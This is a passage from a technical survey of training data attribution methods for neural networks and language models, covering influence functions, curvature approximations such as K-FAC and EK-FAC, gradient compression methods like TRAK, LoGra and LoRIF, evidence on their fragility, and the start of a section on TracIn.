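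Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted changes in a query's loss closely matched the actual changes for the 500 training images with the largest scores. LiSSA, with ten repeats of 5,000 iterations, was also accurate. They then tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. After removing each image, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which is an easier test than retraining from a new random start.

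Koh and Liang also used the scores to find the cause of an error they had planted in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For a misclassified child, the four children in the training set had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. The model's coefficients were less useful for finding the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

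### The Gauss–Newton matrix and damping

The loss of a neural network can curve downwards in some directions, which gives $H$ negative eigenvalues. The expression that conjugate gradient minimises then has no minimum. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes this problem in a model that processes images and text, where the largest influence score rose from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. Any of these scores would have been an arbitrary answer, because it depended on when the computation stopped.

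Most researchers now replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_{\hat y,i}\,J_i$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\hat y,i}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This treats the outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, but it can have zero ones, for example when the data do not constrain every parameter.

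Damping makes the matrix invertible by adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $H^{-1}$. Movement in a direction with curvature $\gamma$ is then multiplied by $1/(\gamma+\lambda)$ instead of $1/\gamma$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the multiplier for a curvature of 10 falls only from 0.1 to 0.099, but for a curvature of 0.0001 it falls from 10,000 to about 10. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters.

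The scores depend on the choice of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is nearly $I/\lambda$, and the ranking becomes that of a plain gradient dot product, which describes the effect of a single extra training step. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore moves the scores from undamped influence towards this one-step influence, and the exact rankings under the two hardly agree. A common setting is a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer, as in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

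### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Conjugate gradient and LiSSA have to be rerun for every query. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse designed in 2015 to speed up training, approximates $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert, and the inverse can be reused across queries. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix.

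Consider a linear layer that turns $M$ inputs $a$ into $P$ outputs through a weight matrix $W$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta a^\top$. Written out as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes\delta$, which multiplies every entry of $a$ by the whole vector $\delta$. The layer's block of $G$ is then an average that K-FAC splits in two:

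$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb E\left[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\right]\approx\mathbb E\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb E\left[\delta\delta^\top\right]=A\otimes S$$

The split would be exact if the inputs and the output gradients were independent. The $\delta$ in these averages come from outputs sampled from the model's predictions. Using the true training labels instead gives the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues consider a poorer substitute.

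The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. To apply this inverse to a gradient, one arranges the gradient as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. This requires inverting the $M\times M$ matrix $A$ and the $P\times P$ matrix $S$.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared component of the gradients in that direction. This matters in transformers, where the gradient for a text is a sum over its $T$ tokens. If the tokens' contributions are independent, the expected square of the sum is $T$ times that of one contribution, but if they are identical, it is $T^2$ times. Grosse and colleagues compute the eigenvectors as if tokens were independent, then measure the curvatures from the full sums. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each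 measured curvature.

For a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, leaving out the bias terms, the methods store:

| | Count | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | $MP$ | 2.4 million |
| The exact block of $G$ | $(MP)^2$ | 5.6 trillion |
| K-FAC | $M^2+P^2$ | 10.0 million |
| EK-FAC | $M^2+P^2+MP$ | 12.4 million |

At four bytes per number, EK-FAC takes about 50 megabytes for this layer and the exact block would take 22 terabytes.

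Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the weights of the MLP layers, not the attention heads. They checked its estimates on several small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model against direct solutions of the optimisation problem that the damped formula approximates, so the check does not test agreement with retraining. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, over several queries, orders of magnitude faster. Both were more accurate than gradient dot products.

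Computing the training gradients then takes the most compute. For a whole pretraining corpus, it takes about as much as pretraining, and the gradients are too large to save for later queries. Grosse and colleagues tried searching only the 10,000 sequences with the greatest word overlap with the query, but this filter can miss related text that shares few words with it. Alternatively, they compressed hundreds of query vectors $s$ to fit in memory together, so that they could compute each training gradient once and use it for all of those queries.

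### Random projection

A full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at half precision. Storing gradients for later queries therefore requires compression, and the simplest kind is random. Draw a $k\times p$ matrix $\Phi$ of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/k$, where $k$ is far smaller than $p$, and store $\Phi g$ in place of each gradient $g$. Each diagonal entry of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a sum of $k$ squares that average $1/k$, and each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products that average zero. The expected value of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is therefore the identity matrix, and

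$$\mathbb E\left[(\Phi g)^\top(\Phi g')\right]=g^\top g'$$

The typical error is about $\|g\|\|g'\|/\sqrt k$, regardless of the number of parameters. With $k=10{,}000$, that is 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This is small compared with the dot product of gradients that point in similar directions, but it can exceed the dot product of gradients that are almost perpendicular. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a $k$ proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all distances between the $n$ gradients of a dataset to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$.

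Influence functions also invert a matrix, and the lemma does not cover that step. The projected score is

$$(\Phi g_q)^\top\left(\Phi G\Phi^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}(\Phi g_z)$$

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that without damping, $k$ must be at least the rank of $G$, which is its number of non-zero eigenvalues. In a large network this can be close to the number of training examples. With damping, $k$ needs to grow only with the effective dimension, $\sum_i\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\lambda)$, where the $\gamma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. Suppose 100 eigenvalues are 1 and a million are 0.00001. The rank is 1,000,100, but with $\lambda=0.1$ the effective dimension is about 191. The guarantee covers gradients in the span of the eigenvectors of $G$ with non-zero eigenvalues. A new query's gradient may have components outside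 this span, and the paper shows that these add an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$.

### TRAK and LoGra

TRAK, the method from the paper that introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), applies random projection to a simplified model. Near the trained parameters, a network's output $f$ is roughly linear in $\theta$, with the gradient $\nabla f$ in the role of the inputs. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression on its own gradients, for which statisticians already had an approximate leave-one-out formula. If $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the projected gradients of the query and of training example $i$, $F$ is the matrix whose rows are all the projected training gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$, the score is

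$$\tau_i=\phi_q^\top(F^\top F)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Examples that the model already predicts with near certainty score close to zero. The original formula also includes a leverage correction and weights in the matrix, but *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) recounts that TRAK's developers found that dropping both made no difference to its predictions. With a handful of trained models, *TRAK* matched the LDS of linear predictors fitted to thousands of retrained models, using a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation.

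The size of the projection limits TRAK on larger models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ can shrink the scores of related examples by a factor of about $k/d$, and those of unrelated examples by less. If $k$ is too small, the ranking no longer separates them. A larger $k$ requires more memory or time. For an 8-billion-parameter model and $k$ of about 4,000, storing the random matrix would take 128 terabytes. TRAK's software avoids this by regenerating the matrix piece by piece, but *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) found that the running time then grows with $k$.

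LoGra, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, uses the structure of a layer's gradient to avoid the large matrix. The gradient is a sum of products $a_t\otimes\delta_t$ over tokens $t$. LoGra projects the two parts separately with small matrices $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_\delta$ and then multiplies the results:

$$(\Phi_a\otimes\Phi_\delta)\sum_t a_t\otimes\delta_t=\sum_t\Phi_a a_t\otimes\Phi_\delta\delta_t$$

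The full gradient never has to exist in memory, and the projection matrices for the 8-billion-parameter model take one gigabyte.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct and one billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to score this text for 256 queries, because it recomputes the training gradients for every small batch of queries. LoGra stores the gradients instead, which took 3.5 terabytes. Building this store would take about 59 hours, after which the same scoring would take less than two hours at the speed they measured. On small models that they could retrain, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but more accurate than TRAK and gradient dot products.

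Raw influence scores often rank outliers with unusually large gradients highest for every query. To correct for this, Choe and colleagues normalise each score by the training example's self-influence. *Under the Influence* (2026) instead multiplies each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ and takes the cosine similarity of the results, which ignores their lengths. Both methods can make the top-ranked examples more relevant to the query, but a normalised score no longer estimates how much removing an example would change the loss, since an example with a large gradient may really have a large effect.

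### LoRIF and current costs

Using more projected dimensions improves accuracy, but it also increases the storage and the size of the matrix to invert. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) reduces both. In the GPT-2 layer above, shrinking each side by a factor of four leaves a projected gradient of $192\times768$, or 147,456 numbers. LoRIF approximates this gradient as the product of a column and a row, which together contain 960 numbers. A rank-$c$ version sums $c$ such products and stores $960c$ numbers.

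The curvature matrix for this layer would still have $147{,}456^2$ entries and take up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most. If $\sigma_i$ is the size of the gradients' variation in direction $i$, the approximate inverse divides by $\sigma_i^2+\lambda$ in the directions it keeps and by $\lambda$ in the others.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using about 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries.

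| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, projected | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

The dot-product method and LoGra used equally large projections, so the gap between 0.058 and 0.312 is strong evidence that the curvature correction matters. Compression also reduces accuracy. Reducing each of GPT-2's projected gradients to a single column and row kept only 30% to 38% of their squared size. Without this compression, the rank-1 version in the table would have scored 0.353 but needed 2,298 GiB. With a smaller projection, LoGra used 144 GiB and reached about the same LDS as rank-1 LoRIF.

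Li and colleagues also measured the effects of removing single examples, using a training set of 1,024 texts, 50 removals and 50 pairs of random seeds. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra, so even LoRIF only partly reproduced their order.

For larger models, the test was how much one extra training step on the top-scoring examples raised the probability of the query's output. On Olmo 3 7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, the gain was 0.99% for LoRIF and 0.55% for LoGra. The formula does not estimate the effect of a single extra update, but on GPT-2 the two kinds of test ranked the gradient-based methods similarly. LoRIF took 72 hours to build its store and about eight minutes to answer 1,000 queries. For Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, building the most accurate store took 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, and the store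 took up 1.3 tebibytes.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reduces storage further. It uses EK-FAC and the training gradients to choose which directions to keep, then stores only the sign of each component and one scale per weight matrix. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this takes about 116 kilobytes per example, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for a full gradient. On GPT-2, the method reached a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per example than LoGra or LoRIF did with 1,536. Retraining OLMo 2 was too expensive, so the tests on that model measured agreement with EK-FAC's rankings. They show how little the compression loses, but not whether EK-FAC's rankings are right.

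Building the store took about a quarter of a second per fine-tuning example on one B200 GPU. If each of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2 32B's training data took as long, a store for all of them would take about 220,000 GPU-hours to build and occupy about 370 terabytes. A large laboratory could manage the storage, and most of the cost would come from computing each document's gradient once.

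## Why influence functions depart from retraining in neural networks

The influence formula predicts the results of retraining well for a regularised logistic regression with plenty of data, which nearly meets the formula's conditions. A neural network can violate all of these conditions at once.

### How each assumption fails

Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute or to avoid overfitting. If someone then removes an example and continues training, part of the change comes from the extra training. Suppose training the one-parameter model on examples $a$ and $b$ stops at $\theta=2.2$ instead of the minimum, 2.4. Continuing without $b$ raises $\theta$ to 3, an increase of 0.8. Continuing with both examples would have raised it by 0.2, so only 0.6 comes from the removal. The influence formula, computed at 2.2, gives 0.44.

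A singular Hessian has at least one direction with zero curvature. For example, if two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output, and the formula divides by zero in that direction. In a direction with negative curvature, the sign of the estimate is reversed, so the formula implies that giving an example more weight makes the model worse on that same example. Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix prevent both problems, but they change what the formula estimates.

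When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the result of retraining depends on where it starts. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and starts from $(0,0)$. It has two training examples, with inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and both have a target of 2. Training on both leads to $(2,0)$. Without the second example, every setting with $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ fits perfectly. Retraining from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, which predicts 1 for the removed example instead of 2. Retraining from $(2,0)$ changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining example. The influence formula also gives zero, so it misses the change that retraining from $(0,0)$ produces.

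Finally, removing an example entirely can be too large a change for a linear estimate, as it was for $a$ in the two-example dataset. This can happen even in a large dataset, where each example's weight of $1/n$ is tiny. If the model has so many parameters that some directions in parameter space depend on just a few examples, removing one of those examples changes the curvature.

### The fragility experiments

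The best-known evidence against influence functions in neural networks comes from Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They first used a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute its Hessian exactly. After training for 60,000 iterations, they removed one training example at a time and continued from the trained parameters for another 7,500 iterations. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the predicted and measured effects of removing each example in the most influential sixth of the training set.

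With weight decay, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the effects of retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was 0.508 even after damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also had lower correlations, and their largest curvature was higher. Since the Hessian was computed exactly, errors in approximating its inverse can't explain these results.

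Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The table gives the rank correlations for the 40 training images with the highest influence on the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
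| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network has about 2,600 parameters and is the type of network on which Koh and Liang reported success. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST but not VGG13 or ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The results also depended on the query. For a CIFAR-10 test image with a median loss, the correlation for ResNet50 with weight decay was only 0.09.

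For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, all correlations were below 0.15. But two extra epochs on the complete training set changed the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. Removing one training image probably has a much smaller effect, so the measured effects were themselves unreliable. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the original experiments and attributed part of the poor agreement to how those experiments measured it.

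### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between retraining and the influence estimate into five steps. They trained a network, removed a random example, and produced a series of models that each differed from the previous one in one way. They repeated this for 20 examples and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs on the training data.

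| Step | What changes | Two-layer network, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters, not the original random ones | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters near their trained values, as damping does | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The objective no longer rewards training for longer | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
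| Linearisation error | A straight-line approximation replaces the optimisation | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | LiSSA replaces the exact inverse | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, the first three were much larger than the last two, though by a smaller margin in the transformer. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they are differences between the answers to different questions, and use "error" only for the last two.

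The non-convergence gap arguably counts in favour of influence functions, since someone asking about a training example does not want to know about the effect of extra training. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because finding out what the model would have been if a document had never been in the dataset requires training from the beginning. Basu and colleagues had found that the two starting points gave similar results in their own check, but the gap was large in most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested.

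Reducing some of these sources increases others. More damping made the linear system easier to solve and kept the parameters where the linear approximation is accurate, but it widened the proximity gap. Weight decay reduced all five. Wider networks had less linearisation error, but Bae and colleagues, unlike Basu and colleagues, found no strong relationship with depth.

### The proximal Bregman response function

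After the first three steps, the remaining target is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained model would change if an optimiser tried to raise the loss on $z$ while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they are now. If $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at the point where training stopped and $f(\theta,x)$ for the model's output, the PBRF for removing $z$ is

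$$\theta^{\mathrm{PBRF}}=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\right]$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far a new output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$. With $L_i(y)$ for the loss of output $y$ on example $i$, it is

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

This is the loss minus its linear approximation at the old output. For half the squared error it equals $\frac12(y-y^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on the true label. The model's own predictions replace the labels, so $\theta^s$ minimizes the first and third terms even if training stopped early. Any change in the parameters therefore comes from the middle term, which represents the removal.

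Replacing the outputs with straight-line approximations in $\theta$, and the divergence with a quadratic one, gives the condition

$$(G+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^s)=\frac1n\nabla\ell(z,\theta^s)$$

Its solution is the damped Gauss–Newton influence formula. In the one-parameter model stopped at 2.2, the PBRF for removing $b$ without damping raises $\theta$ by 0.55. The influence estimate is 0.44, which is much closer to 0.55 than to the 0.8 from continued training without $b$.

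In real networks, too, influence estimates matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, their rank correlation was $-0.06$ with the effects of retraining from scratch, 0.09 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.76 with the PBRF. For AlexNet the values were $-0.08$, 0.58 and 0.99, and for LeNet 0.12, 0.25 and 0.52. Each correlation is based on only 20 removals. Bae and colleagues removed examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues tested those with the highest scores, whose effects are easier to measure. This may explain part of the difference between their results.

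The PBRF has become the usual justification for applying influence functions to neural networks. Grosse and colleagues checked the accuracy of EK-FAC against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a reformulation without the unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify the damped formula.

A high correlation with the PBRF shows that an influence estimate approximates the solution to the PBRF's optimisation problem well. It doesn't show that this is the problem an investigator cares about, particularly since the investigator partly defines it by choosing $\lambda$. Bae and colleagues answer that many uses don't need exact retraining effects, and they show that the PBRF can find mislabelled examples. That supports using the scores to clean a dataset, but gives much less support to a claim that deleting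 a certain document would have prevented a certain output.

### Sensitivity to further training

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a reference that uses ordinary training. They consider someone who has the final model and the training data but no checkpoints, as is common with downloaded models. This person cannot find out what each example contributed in the past, but can measure how sensitive the model is to the example now. The procedure is to train the final model $\theta^f$ a little further, once with the example and once without, and compare the results:

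$$a_i=\mathbb E\left[\ell\big(q,\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D\setminus z_i)\big)-\ell\big(q,\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D)\big)\right]$$

Here $\Delta\theta(D)$ is the change from further training on $D$. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of training for longer, and averaging over random data orders reduces noise.

A simple case shows why the amount of further training matters. Suppose the loss has curvature $\gamma$ in some direction and the removed example has a constant gradient $g$ there. After $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the runs with and without the example differ by

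$$\frac gn\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\gamma)^k}{\gamma}$$

After one step, the parameter shift along a direction is $\eta g/n$, whatever the curvature, so a plain gradient dot product gives the right ranking. After many steps, the shift approaches $g/(n\gamma)$, which is the influence-function estimate. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and equal $g$, the parameters move equally far along directions with curvatures of 100 and 1 after one step. After 1,000 steps, they have moved about 63 times as far along the flat direction as along the steep one.

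Wei and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, and on film-review sentiment with BERT. They left out 50 or 100 examples, one at a time, and repeated each run with up to 100 random seeds. They then used cosine similarity to compare the measured sensitivities with each method's scores.

| Method | Agreement with further training |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Among the best at first, then falls as training continues |
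| Gradient cosine similarity | Same pattern, generally lower |
| DataInf | Almost the same as the dot product, usually slightly better |
| Conjugate gradient and LiSSA, with Gauss–Newton | Steady or rising, but never as high as the best dot-product result |
| LiSSA with the true Hessian | Worse than with Gauss–Newton |
| EK-FAC | As good as LiSSA or better on the three largest datasets, worse on the other three |
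| TRAK with one model | Poor |

DataInf approximates influence functions quickly by averaging many simple inverses instead of inverting an average. Its scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with dot-product scores, so its curvature correction changed the scores very little.

All methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews than on the tabular datasets. For each film-review query, all but one or two of the measured sensitivities were near zero. When Wei and colleagues used retraining from scratch as the reference for two of the tabular datasets, the gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with it. Defining attribution in terms of the final model therefore removes a mismatch in principle, but existing methods still estimate this form of attribution poorly for images and text.

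Their derivation suggests a possible improvement. If training stopped early, the usual formula leaves out a term for how further training would move the parameters. Near a minimum, including this term amounts to computing the example's gradient after that movement. In the one-parameter model stopped at 2.2, the correction changes the estimate from 0.44 to 0.48, the value the formula would give at the minimum. Wei and colleagues did not include the correction in their main comparison.

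### Whether better curvature gives better attribution

If influence functions measure something other than the effect of retraining, a more exact Hessian might not bring their estimates closer to retraining results. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), using small networks and 1,797 images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

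More exact curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The true Hessian did at least as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix, followed by a Gauss–Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total fall in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC:

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 | After 1,000 |
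|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's factorisation | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| K-FAC's less accurate curvatures | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss–Newton matrix omits a Hessian term that shrinks as the model fits its training data, so using it does little harm late in training. Early in training, this approximation caused most of the fall in LDS but only 3.5% of the error in the inverse, so the overall size of an approximation error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every method, including the exact Hessian, so part of the problem does not come from approximating the curvature.

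These results don't contradict the near-zero correlations that Bae and Wei reported for retraining from scratch. The effects of removing half the data, averaged over 50 seeds, are much easier to measure than those of removing single examples. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and ignored curvatures smaller than 0.0001, which differs from common practice in large models. They did not test convolutional networks or transformers.

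### Correcting for full removal

The straight-line extrapolation has a simple partial remedy. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the Hessian of the data that remain after the removal:

$$\Delta\theta_i=\frac1n\,H_{-i}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta^*),\qquad H_{-i}=H-\frac1n\nabla^2\ell(z_i,\theta^*)$$

This is one step of Newton's method, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the new loss. For linear and logistic regression, it equals the ordinary influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, so it needs no further matrix inversion. In the one-parameter model trained to its minimum, this correction matches retraining exactly.

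In ordinary linear regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples it is 0.5, so a typical estimate is half the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence functions, which correct for leverage, on logistic regressions for images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled ones closely matched retraining in nearly every case.

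This helps explain why earlier studies found estimates that were too small but in roughly the right order. If all examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by about the same number. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the leverages apparently differed enough that ordinary influence functions ranked whole groups of images wrongly. Underestimation can also hide poisoned data. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set, the copy changed the prediction, but the ordinary formula underestimated its effect.

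This can be reconciled with the tiny linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues measured, because they measured them after adding damping, which lowers leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins likewise found that ordinary influence functions became accurate under strong regularisation. The correction addresses only one of the four failed assumptions. It still starts from a minimum and adds up single-example effects, and Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression.

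### Tests on fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They scored the fine-tuning examples with DataInf, LiSSA and a gradient dot product, and compared these methods with a search for examples that produce similar internal representations.

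In one test, 20 of the fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, and the rest were harmless. The queries were other harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered. In the other tests, the examples belonged to several categories, such as emotions or types of sentence transformation. The table shows how often the top-ranked example came from the expected category:

| Test | Model | Three gradient-based methods | Representation similarity |
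|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of examples | Llama-2 | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% of examples | Llama-2 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Harmful data, 8% of examples | Mistral | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% |
| Five emotions | Llama-2 | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten sentence transformations | Llama-2 | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | Llama-2 | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |

These tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the query's category. Li and colleagues did not check this by removing individual examples and retraining. A similarity search has an advantage in these tests because examples from one category resemble each other, whether or not they affected the output. A harmless example could also influence the output, for instance by teaching the model to answer in numbered steps.

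The harmful-data test has better support. Llama-2 complied with 90.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixed data, but only 0.48% after fine-tuning on the harmless data alone. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the compliance, and a method that almost always ranks a harmless example first would be little help in finding them. But if the 20 harmful examples taught the same thing, removing any one of them could have little effect, and a low score would correctly estimate that effect.

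The tests also left out some methods, including EK-FAC. LiSSA and the dot product differed by less than one percentage point in most comparisons, so LiSSA's curvature correction evidently had little effect on the ranking. Wei and colleagues found the same of DataInf. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these low-compute, unnormalised scores than against well-computed influence functions.

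Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures: errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the possibility that a change in parameters does not correspond to a change in behaviour. The third depends partly on what an investigator measures. Influence functions convert the parameter change into a change in the query's loss, but the loss on a long answer can be a poor measure of whether the model refuses or complies. The poisoning experiment on Qwen3-8B had the same problem, and a narrower measure of behaviour made detection much more accurate.

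## TracIn: adding up gradient agreement over training

Influence functions start from the finished model and estimate how it would respond to a change in the training data. TracIn instead adds up how much the query's loss fell at the training steps that used a given example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a model trained to a minimum. Later papers usually cite the paper as Pruthi et al.

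### From single-step loss changes to a score

Suppose that SGD uses one training example $z_t$ at each step $t$. The idealised score of example $z$ is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used $z$:

$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\left[\ell(q,\theta_t)-\ell(q,\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

A positive score marks a helpful example, or "proponent", and a negative score marks a harmful one, or "opponent". Every step belongs to exactly one example, so adding up the scores of all $n$ examples covers every step once. Each intermediate loss then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the first and last losses:

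$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z_i,q)=\ell(q,\theta_0)-\ell(q,\theta_T)$$

The TracIn scores therefore divide the whole improvement on the query among the training examples. By contrast, influence scores add up to zero at a minimum of the average training loss, because the training gradients sum to zero there.

In the same one-parameter model, training starts from $\theta=1$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and the query has $x=1$ and $y=3$. Training on $a$ alone moves $\theta$ to 1.8 and lowers the query's loss from 2 to 0.72. Training on $b$ then moves $\theta$ back to 1.62 and raises the loss to 0.952. The scores are 1.28 for $a$ and $-0.232$ for $b$, and their sum, 1.048, is the total fall in the query's loss.

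Real training uses mini-batches, where many examples together cause one change in the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that crediting the whole change to every member of the batch would not separate the examples that helped from those that did harm. A first-order expansion of the query's loss solves this problem:

$$\ell(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\ell(q,\theta_t)+\nabla\ell(q,\theta_t)^\top(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

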